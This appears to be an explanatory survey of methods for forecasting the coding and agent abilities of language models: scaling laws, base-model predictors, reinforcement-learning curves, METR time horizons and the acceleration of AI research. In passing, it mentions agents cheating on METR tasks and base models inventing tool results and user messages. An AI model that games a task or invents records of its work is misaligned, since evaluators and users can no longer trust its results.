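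Selecting which cases to report can also make forecasts look less accurate than they usually are. van Adrichem and colleagues report that giving models hints cut the median forecasting error on maths and exam questions from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models of a family predicted a score near 100% on a maths competition for a model that scored 12%. Those two models had scored close to zero, so almost any curve would have fitted them. With hints, the error was 3 points. But the main results leave out every combination of family and test where all the models scored above zero, because those are easier to forecast with an ordinary curve. The 21-point error therefore applies to hard cases and is weak evidence of how accurate ordinary forecasts are in general.

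How far ahead a study predicts and how many models it uses explain much of the remaining differences in accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues used models trained at dozens of budgets to predict results at a budget at most 6.7 times larger. In the GSM8K study, errors grew once the gap exceeded a factor of about a hundred. With only three to five models spread over several orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth rise can look like a jump. Epoch AI and Ruan and colleagues both think this misled earlier researchers.

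Forecasters also need less information to use a curve based on compute. They need only the plan for the large model, whereas methods that use simple benchmark scores or expert solutions require the model itself, or at least the beginning of its training run. It is therefore not surprising that these methods often predict better.

There is still little evidence for software from tests that nobody picked for their results. HumanEval and LBPP are the only coding tests here with a published error for forecasts of larger models' scores from compute alone, and both involve writing short, self-contained Python programs. Two successes over a sevenfold increase in compute are encouraging, but they are too few to estimate how often forecasts of coding scores fail or how common large errors are.

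## Predicting software agents from models that are not yet agents

The forecasts that worked best for code predicted how well a model would write short Python functions, which a base model can do as soon as pre-training ends. A coding agent also has to search a repository, run commands, read the results and correct its own edits, and it learns much of this in post-training. Forecasting an agent before pre-training therefore requires predicting both the base model's abilities and how further training will change them.

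### Base models that score zero

The simplest test, giving a base model an agent's tools and counting the tasks it solves, can be a poor predictor of how the model will score after post-training. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA tried this test on six base models, using SWE-bench Verified, in *Before They Can Solve* (2026). Five solved no tasks, yet their post-trained versions scored between 38.8% and 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen 3.5 35B, solved 20.2% of the tasks, but its post-trained version ranked only fourth.

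An agent's tools accept commands only in an exact format. A base model has learned to continue text, so it often continues the transcript instead of calling a tool. When Yu and colleagues prompted one base model to make a tool call, 47.9% of its outputs were prose, and more than half of those contained invented tool results or user messages. They suspect that Qwen did better because it was more familiar with the format, not because it was better at coding. A score of zero therefore doesn't help predict whether a base model will become a mediocre agent or an excellent one.

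### Fine-tuning weak models to find where an ability begins

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to get information from small models that do no better than chance on a task when prompted with a few examples. After they trained these models further on solved examples of the task, some of them began to beat chance. As pre-training loss fell, the scores of both prompted and fine-tuned models stayed flat at first and then rose. But the fine-tuned models' scores began to rise at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models, and at a higher loss still when the models had more examples to train on.

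Their formula for this is

$$\text{score} = A\,\max\big(E(D) - L,\; 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where L is the pre-training loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E(D) is the loss at which scores start to rise. B is the score at the floor, A is the steepness of the rise, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Suppose that k is 0.1, α is 1 and C is 1.6, with natural logarithms. Scores then start to rise at a loss of 2.50 after training on 8,000 examples, and at 2.22 after training on 500. Setting D to 5, for a prompt with five examples, gives 1.76. A researcher whose best model has a loss of 2.0 can measure the first two numbers and use them to forecast the third.

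Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved versions of the 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which scores actually began to rise. They then removed the strongest 3-billion-parameter versions from the fit to test how far ahead the method could predict. It still worked with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed at MMLU, and 3.9 times less for GSM8K. The difference was only 2.3 times for CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA.

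These were back-tests, but the method can also be used before anyone trains the larger model. Snell and colleagues tried this on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of them with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 0.16% with 70 billion. After fine-tuning all three models on different amounts of APPS data, Snell and colleagues forecast that prompted models would start to improve at a loss about 0.15 lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's. Under LLaMA 2's scaling law, a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

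Nobody could check the forecast, because the LLaMA 2 family stops at 70 billion parameters. The conversion does show that the standard of success was loose. If a drop of 0.15 in loss takes a model from 70 to 325 billion parameters, an error of 0.1 corresponds to nearly a factor of three in size. The forecast also covers only the point where scores first rise above the floor, and gives little indication of how quickly they climb afterwards.

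This fourfold gap in compute is much smaller than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, but OpenAI used only problems that its small models sometimes solved, while Snell and colleagues were trying to predict success from models that had not yet shown any. They warn that fine-tuning may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Turning agents' work into questions

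Another approach is to remove the tools from the test. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) built *APTBench* because the usual measures of base models predicted so little about their performance as agents. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 were spread over 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training.

Some questions used records of agents that had fixed software issues, each cut off partway. A base model had to choose the best next plan from several options or write the exact next command. In other questions, it had to find the faulty lines, choose a patch that works, or pick a test that would expose the fault. Further questions came from the set-up instructions of 489 research repositories, for a total of 3,727 questions on software.

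Qwen3 models scored 24.3% with 1.7 billion parameters and 38.8% with 4 billion. SmolLM, with 3 billion parameters, scored 24.3%. Qin and colleagues think training data explains most of the difference between models of similar size. APTBench scores correlated with later performance on SWE-bench Verified much more strongly than MMLU scores did.

NVIDIA's researchers audited 1,682 of the multiple-choice questions and classed 727 of them, or 43.2%, as invalid because the official answer was wrong or was not the only right one. They classed 90.5% of the questions about handling set-up errors as invalid. One question asked how a dataset had been processed, and the official answer was to reinstall a software package. In another, options A and C were the same sentence, but only A was accepted. The exact percentage deserves some caution because the audit relied on automated review and the auditors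 were proposing a rival method, but these examples are hard to defend.

Despite its flaws, the test worked. Yu and colleagues ran APTBench on ten base models, and the rank correlation with the post-trained versions' SWE-bench Verified scores was 0.879. For APTBench's questions about web research, the correlation was 0.903. It reached 0.988 for one subset, which scores short answers in Chinese by how many words they share with the official answer, even though writing such answers has very little to do with fixing Python repositories. Presumably the stronger base models were stronger at nearly everything, so a test can rank the ten models correctly without measuring much about coding.

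*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach outside programming. Its test, RuDE, is based on the idea that a model may recognise a good answer before it can write one. The test shows a base model two answers of about the same length, one that meets every criterion on a list and one made to break between one and five of them. Across 16 base models, accuracy on these pairs correlated at more than 0.9 with the scores of the post-trained versions.

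Li and colleagues also trained three of the models with the same reinforcement learning on medical questions. After training, Qwen3-4B outperformed the larger Qwen2.5-7B, as RuDE had predicted. But Qwen2.5-7B had chosen the better medical answer only 40.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The model may have failed to answer in the required format. If so, RuDE partly measures the difficulty with formats that it was meant to avoid. They tested medicine, law, finance, complex instructions and creative writing, but not code.

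### The edit that makes the tests pass

NVIDIA's own method uses a program's tests to decide which answers are right. It works like this:

1. A strong agent solves a software task while the researchers record every step. The agents here ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.
2. The researchers replay the record in a fresh copy of the repository and run the task's tests at different points. They look for the first edit after which the tests pass, which they call the decisive step.
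3. They give a base model the whole record up to that step, as plain text, and examine how it handles the next move.

The record supplies everything a base model can't yet do for itself, such as finding the right file and calling the tools correctly, leaving only the edit that solves the problem. The earlier steps are a less useful test, because a model that predicts them well may only be good at imitating the agent's habits.

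One measure is how likely the base model finds the decisive edit. The researchers give it in bits per byte, the version of loss that Marin forecast for code,

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j} \log_2 p(t_j \mid \text{everything before } t_j)$$

where the t's are the tokens of the edit and |B| is its length in bytes. On one set of tasks, Qwen 3.5 35B averaged 0.092 and Nemotron Nano, a small NVIDIA model, averaged 0.149. For an edit of 400 bytes, those averages come to about 37 and 60 bits, so Qwen would be roughly seven million times as likely to write exactly that edit.

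Likelihood can miss a one-character mistake that breaks a program, so the researchers also ask the base model to pick the decisive edit from four options. The other three are edits that different models proposed at the same point and that failed the tests. Every question appears four times, each time with the options in a different order, because models tend to favour particular answer letters. Using only the first order would have swapped the top two models in the ranking.

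The last measure lets the base model write its own edit. The model gets up to 32 attempts at each task, with at most three steps per attempt, and any edit that passes the tests counts. It still needs help with the format, so the researchers' software supplies the opening characters of a tool call and the model continues from there. In a trial on eight tasks, this raised the share of usable commands from 27% to 50%.

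These are the results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of original engineering tasks (not the tuned model with a similar name), beside the scores that the post-trained versions reached on SWE-bench Verified, in percent:

| Base model | Picks the working edit | Writes a working edit in 32 attempts | SWE-bench Verified after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.3 | 45.8 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.2 | 40.0 | 79.0 |
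| Hy3 Preview | 50.8 | 26.7 | 78.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.5 | 21.7 | 71.3 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 46.1 | 26.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 38.8 | 25.0 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron Super | 41.2 | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 35.6 | 10.8 | 57.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 34.8 | 10.8 | 52.0 |
| Nemotron Nano | 28.7 | 2.5 | 38.8 |

Guessing would pick the working edit 25% of the time, so Nemotron Nano barely beats chance.

### How well the order held up

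The rank correlations with the last column differ enormously from test to test:

| Test of the base model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of the decisive edit | 0.964 |
| Writing a working edit in 32 attempts | 0.951 |
| Picking the working edit | 0.867 |
| RepoBench (completing code that depends on other files) | 0.830 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.758 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.455 |
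| MBPP (short Python problems) | 0.091 |
| HumanEval | −0.394 |

With only ten models, HumanEval's correlation of −0.394 could easily have arisen by chance, so it doesn't show that models which write worse functions become better agents. HumanEval more likely predicted poorly because modern base models all do well on such tests. Their MBPP scores, for example, range only from 67.2% to 86.0%, which leaves little room to separate models whose scores as agents later differ by more than 40 points. HumanEval was the most useful benchmark when Ruan and colleagues predicted agents' scores in 2024, but models then differed much more in their ability to write a function. A forecaster who relied on that earlier result would have ranked the 2026 models badly.

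The advantage over RepoBench is less certain, because a correlation of 0.83 across ten models is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.96. Results also depend on the agent's task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on the command line, the correlation for the likelihood measure fell to 0.833, while the correlation for writing a working edit remained high at 0.930.

Each company had post-trained its model in its own way, so a base model might have ranked near the top because its company was good at post-training. To check this, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on the same 16.8 billion tokens. Nemotron Nano then scored 28.5% on SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron Super 53.1% and Qwen 61.2%, the same order as before. All three measures gave this order when the researchers built them from a benchmark called SWE-Pro, but two of them swapped a pair of models when built from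 DeepSWE tasks. A random ordering of three models is right one time in six, so although this check could have exposed a serious problem, the agreement is only weak evidence that the measures work.

The same experiment shows that ranking models well is not enough to forecast their scores. The companies' own versions of these three models scored 7 to 10 points higher than NVIDIA's, though both started from the same base models. Differences in the testing software may explain some of that gap, but post-training must explain a good part of it. A straight line fitted to the likelihood results for all ten models would typically miss the scores of those same models by about 4 points. The study doesn't try to forecast the score of any model outside the ten.

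A more basic limit for predicting before training is that the method needs a finished base model and an agent that can already do the task. A company building the most capable model so far could use records from its previous agent, but only for tasks that agent solved, and the tasks it couldn't solve are usually the ones of interest. The record also includes the search for the fault, so the test doesn't show whether the new model could have done that search itself.

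In principle, a developer could measure the likelihood that a series of small base models assigns to decisive edits and extrapolate to a planned model, much as Meta did with the loss on exam answers for Llama 3. This seems worth trying, but the ten models in NVIDIA's study come from several companies and don't form such a series.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

All of these tests assume that a base model already contains much of what post-training will bring out. This assumption is most doubtful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts (for example by running tests), and training makes successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. A model with a 1% pass rate has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but with a 0.01% pass rate the chance is about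 0.16%.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) turns this into a theory. Coverage is the probability that a base model puts on good responses, and the paper argues that it is both necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed. Average loss can be a poor guide to coverage. A model may have a low loss because it predicts ordinary code well, yet give almost no probability to the one unusual edit that fixes a bug. NVIDIA's researchers built their tests on this idea.

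Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning methods only sharpen abilities a model already has. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but their reasoning stayed within the bounds of what their base models could do. If this holds generally, forecasters could sample a base model thousands of times and treat its coverage, the set of problems it ever solves, as a ceiling on what the model could solve after such training. But Yue and colleagues suggested that the result might not apply to agents, because the training they studied had no repeated interaction with an environment. Such interaction might let a model find something new.

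In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small model that searches a set of documents. They gave it 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. They included 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. After reinforcement learning, the model could answer five of these that the original model had never answered, but it lost one that the original had answered. When the model was instead fine-tuned on expert examples of the same training problems, it gained three and lost seven.

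The paper describes the five gains as a real expansion of ability, but the numbers are too small to show this. On maths problems not used in the training, the same model gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of the noise. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of six changes would be gains about 11% of the time. A model that fails a problem 64 times in a row could still have a true success rate of 4% on it.

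Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that both sides can be right. They trained Qwen and Gemma models on maths problems, and one Qwen model on maths and code, and gave each up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. The trained models usually did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. However, on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on maths raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the range of problems Qwen could solve grew or shrank depending on whether the training data included code.

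They also looked at how the models solved problems. On one programming problem, all 16 answers from the base model compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of 16 answers from the trained model used binary search, which is much faster. This is not necessarily a new ability, because the base model may well have been able to use binary search but done so too rarely for it to appear in 16 samples. Cheng and colleagues prove that training can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of finding a successful strategy, 1,024 attempts will find one only about 10% of the time. If training raises that chance to 1%, they will almost certainly find one.

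If such an ability doesn't appear in a thousand samples from the base model, the forecast will leave it out, whether or not the ability counts as new.

Sampling is still one of the better guides available. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that base models with a higher pass@k on maths problems generally also had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a model's score after fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict its performance after reinforcement learning, but its loss on unseen examples and its pass@k at large k are more informative.

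Predicting which individual problems a model will learn to solve is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared several predictors of the gain on each problem for two base models. The best predictor was another post-trained version of the same base model, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34. The best measurement of the base model itself had correlations of 0.36 and 0.17. Even a correlation of 0.52 leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and a company post-training a new base model for the first time has no other post-trained version to use.

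### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Once reinforcement learning has begun, the early part of the run can help predict the rest. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on finding a law for this. They settled on an S-shaped curve,

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

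where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. Half of the total gain has arrived when C reaches C_mid, and B sets how steep the curve is.

An S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one training run closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The test problems were maths problems held out from the training data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since its first release, notes that the S-shape also held for maths and code separately when the model trained on both.

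Predicting the effect of doubling the compute is a weak test if the run is already near its ceiling. Suppose the pass rate starts at 30%, the ceiling is 61%, C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The pass rate is then 58.7% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 59.8% at 100,000, so a prediction of no change would be off by about one percentage point. The ceiling is also hard to know in advance. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and few people forecasting an agent's ability would think to ask about that. Khatri and colleagues also had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours to get a stable fit, so the method can't help anyone decide whether to start a run.

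Cheng and colleagues tried the S-shaped curve on a wider range of tests. They also tried a straight line on a logarithmic axis, the shape Meta reported for its Muse Spark model. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Both fitted the early results almost perfectly, and nothing in those results showed which would fit better later. The model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. The forecasts were good for maths but much less reliable for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated from step to step.

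Longer forecasts have worked in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extrapolated across a hundredfold increase in compute for networks learning to play two video games. Measuring progress with Elo ratings, as in chess, helped because they were much more predictable than the average game score.

None of these studies fitted a curve to the performance of an agent repairing software in a repository. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) does report SWE-bench Verified scores during reinforcement learning. One model went from 61.2% to 60.4% over 20 steps. A second version, given extra training on agents' work before post-training, started about two points ahead and kept that lead. Twenty steps is too short to measure any gain from reinforcement learning or to predict the final score of a longer run.

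## Forecasts from trends and from human forecasters

Most people who want to know how well next year's models will program can't see any company's training plans, but they can extend the trend in past models' scores and release dates. This predicts when some model will reach a given level, but not which model or how. The designers of a particular network can still learn something from the trend, since a model built to compete with the best will probably score near it.

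### Measuring ability by the length of a task

Tracking a long trend requires a scale that outlasts individual benchmarks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after about a year and a half. The benchmark's successors have different tasks, so their scores don't form a single trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR put easy and hard tests on a single scale by measuring how long each task takes a person.

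METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take many hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
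3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\beta \log_2 (t/h)}}$$

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

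The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model. These two figures imply a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance on a one-hour task, a 30% chance on a twenty-hour task, and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

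The horizon measures the difficulty of a task rather than how long an agent works on it, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. METR times people who are new to the code. A developer who knows the project may need far less time, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours' work for a new contractor.

A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

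### The trend and its revisions

In March 2025 METR published its first trend, which showed that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for models going back to 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

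A revised task set followed in January 2026, which added more long tasks and removed some faulty ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, the new estimates show horizons growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024. The commentary forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. At that point, companies have less room to keep multiplying the compute they use for it.

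Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of ability it examined. Researchers fitted several candidate curves to each measure and checked which best predicted results left out of the fit. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

By February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from one hour in March 2025 would have given three hours by then, and even a four-month doubling time would have given less than seven. Anyone who extended the original trend would have correctly predicted that horizons would keep growing, but would have underestimated the February 2026 figure by a factor of four. According to the technology writer Naam in *The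 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% reliability a little later.

METR was also running out of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, it needs tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its revised set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was therefore uncertain, with a central figure under five hours and an upper limit over 20. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

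In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Progress still looks exponential on the tasks that a program can mark, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on the open-ended tasks, where they had to design new evaluations of AI and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

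### Seven months or four

The choice of doubling time matters more than anything else in these forecasts. If the horizon is h₀ at the start and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{\,t/d}$$

Over the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026, one hour would grow to eight hours if the doubling time is seven months (three doublings), or to about 38 hours if it is four months (5.25 doublings).

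| Doubling time | Horizon in December 2026 | When it reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8 hours | mid-2029 |
| 5 months | 18 hours | April 2028 |
| 4 months | 38 hours | August 2027 |

An error in the starting point shifts the forecast dates much less than an error in the doubling time, whose effect grows the further ahead the forecast goes. If the horizon in March 2025 was really 30 minutes, each date in the last column should be one doubling later, or four to seven months.

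METR's older tasks cannot measure horizons this long, so forecasters have estimated them indirectly. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, converted Anthropic's index of benchmark scores into a time horizon and put the best models at 30 to 40 hours. According to Naam, the usual rule of thumb is that about five points on Epoch AI's similar index correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Todd's range includes the 38 hours in the table, but it only weakly confirms that figure, because the rule comes from models with much shorter horizons and nobody derived the range by timing people on tasks of that length.

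### Forecasts of test scores

A month before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a forecaster outside the company used published scaling laws to predict its results. The forecaster estimated GPT-4's training compute, calculated its loss and converted the loss into an MMLU score using a straight line fitted to older models. The forecast was 79.4%, above the record of 75.2%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

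The seven-point error was about 8% of GPT-4's score, but the forecast implied about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave. The forecaster had also guessed about a quarter of the training compute that Epoch AI later estimated, and did not expect the model to accept images. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, so the forecast tested what an outsider could infer without the company's data. The forecast covered exam questions and did not cover code.

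Forecasts for software agents came later. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2025, using only public information. Their method has two steps:

$$\text{Elo} = c \cdot \text{date} + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(e \cdot \text{Elo} + f)$$

The first line extends the rise in the best models' Elo ratings, which come from users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The second converts a rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve σ. The constants c, d, e and f are fitted. In back-tests on six general benchmarks, this method had a typical error of 9.5 points for the best models, compared with 12.5 points for predicting scores directly from release dates. A version that replaced Elo with a summary of other benchmark scores had a slightly lower error, 8.2 points, but many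 of the leading models lacked the scores it needed.

They made two forecasts for January 2026 because an agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of the tasks in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. They expected agents in the simple scaffold to solve 54% and the best reported agents to solve 87%.

The second forecast, about 87%, was six points above the best score OpenAI could cite in February 2026, which was 80.9%. That is well within the typical error of the back-tests, but the gap is larger relative to the failure rate, since the best agents failed about 19% of the tasks and the forecast implied 13%. The flawed tasks that OpenAI later found make the forecast look less reasonable, because a model that solved every other task and none of those would have scored about 84%, less than the forecast.

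Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for the new reasoning models. On this benchmark, their forecast was too high. They also expected the best score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. That interval is so wide that almost no plausible result could have quickly shown the forecast to be wrong. The forecast of 54% is harder to check because someone would have to run the newer models in the same simple scaffold.

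Human forecasters had less practice predicting coding scores. In 2022, an earlier attempt by Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues to predict the best models' results covered mathematics problems and MMLU.

### *AI 2027* and the length of real tasks

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI increasingly takes over the work of AI research. It predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score that August was 74.9%, and the record was still below 85% the following February.

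The scenario's forecasts of task length were bolder. It predicted that by late 2026 models would complete software tasks that take a person months, measured on a scale like METR's. Naam compares this with figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their own research. After an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, agents handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. By this comparison, the original scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100, and horizons estimated from benchmark indices are 33 to 41 times too long.

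Some of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of task length, since an expert in the area may be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. But a tenfold difference is too small to explain a factor of 33, let alone 100. The scenario includes the caveat that benchmark lengths might not carry over to real work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Taking each group at its middle length, a logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, and a curve through the March figures crosses it at about 50 minutes. At that rate, the task length at which agents succeed half the time doubles every five months, close to what METR finds on benchmarks.

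The same two curves reach 80% success at tasks of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so reliable performance on short tasks hardly improved. The curves are very rough, because each has only two points and the 80% figures are extrapolated far below two hours. Still, they suggest that agents became more likely to finish long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, which could explain how Naam finds real-world horizons growing much more slowly than forecast while OpenAI reports that success on longer tasks doubled.

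The type of task also made a large difference, which a forecast of one overall horizon would not show. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

### A faster pace at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment that changed several forecasters' minds. Its staff had spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

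The best public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Staff told METR that this help came mainly from working alongside AI, and less from agents doing research alone. That would fit with agents still being unreliable on longer tasks.

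Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by exactly how much.

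The factor of two is also open to doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so spending on staff, data or experiments could still matter. The factor could also prove too low if AI soon takes over more of the research and speeds it up further.

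The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic, however, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, drawing on data from inside the company.

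A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows at its old rate and total progress doubles, methods must improve two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
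3. Easy improvements run out sooner at the faster pace, so keeping it up takes still more, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of up to 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But the reports came from informal polls on Slack, and METR considered them very weak evidence. The second step also depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour contributed only a third, the required speed-up would be 8 to 27 times.

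### Forecasters who changed their minds

Forecasters' expectations can change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

The group had first based that date on METR's time horizons. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described huge weaknesses in this approach in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to replacing engineers, or whether any finite horizon would, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upwards. They preferred a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI, but their dates moved only slightly. This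 method estimates how quickly uplift minus one doubles, then extends the trend to the uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

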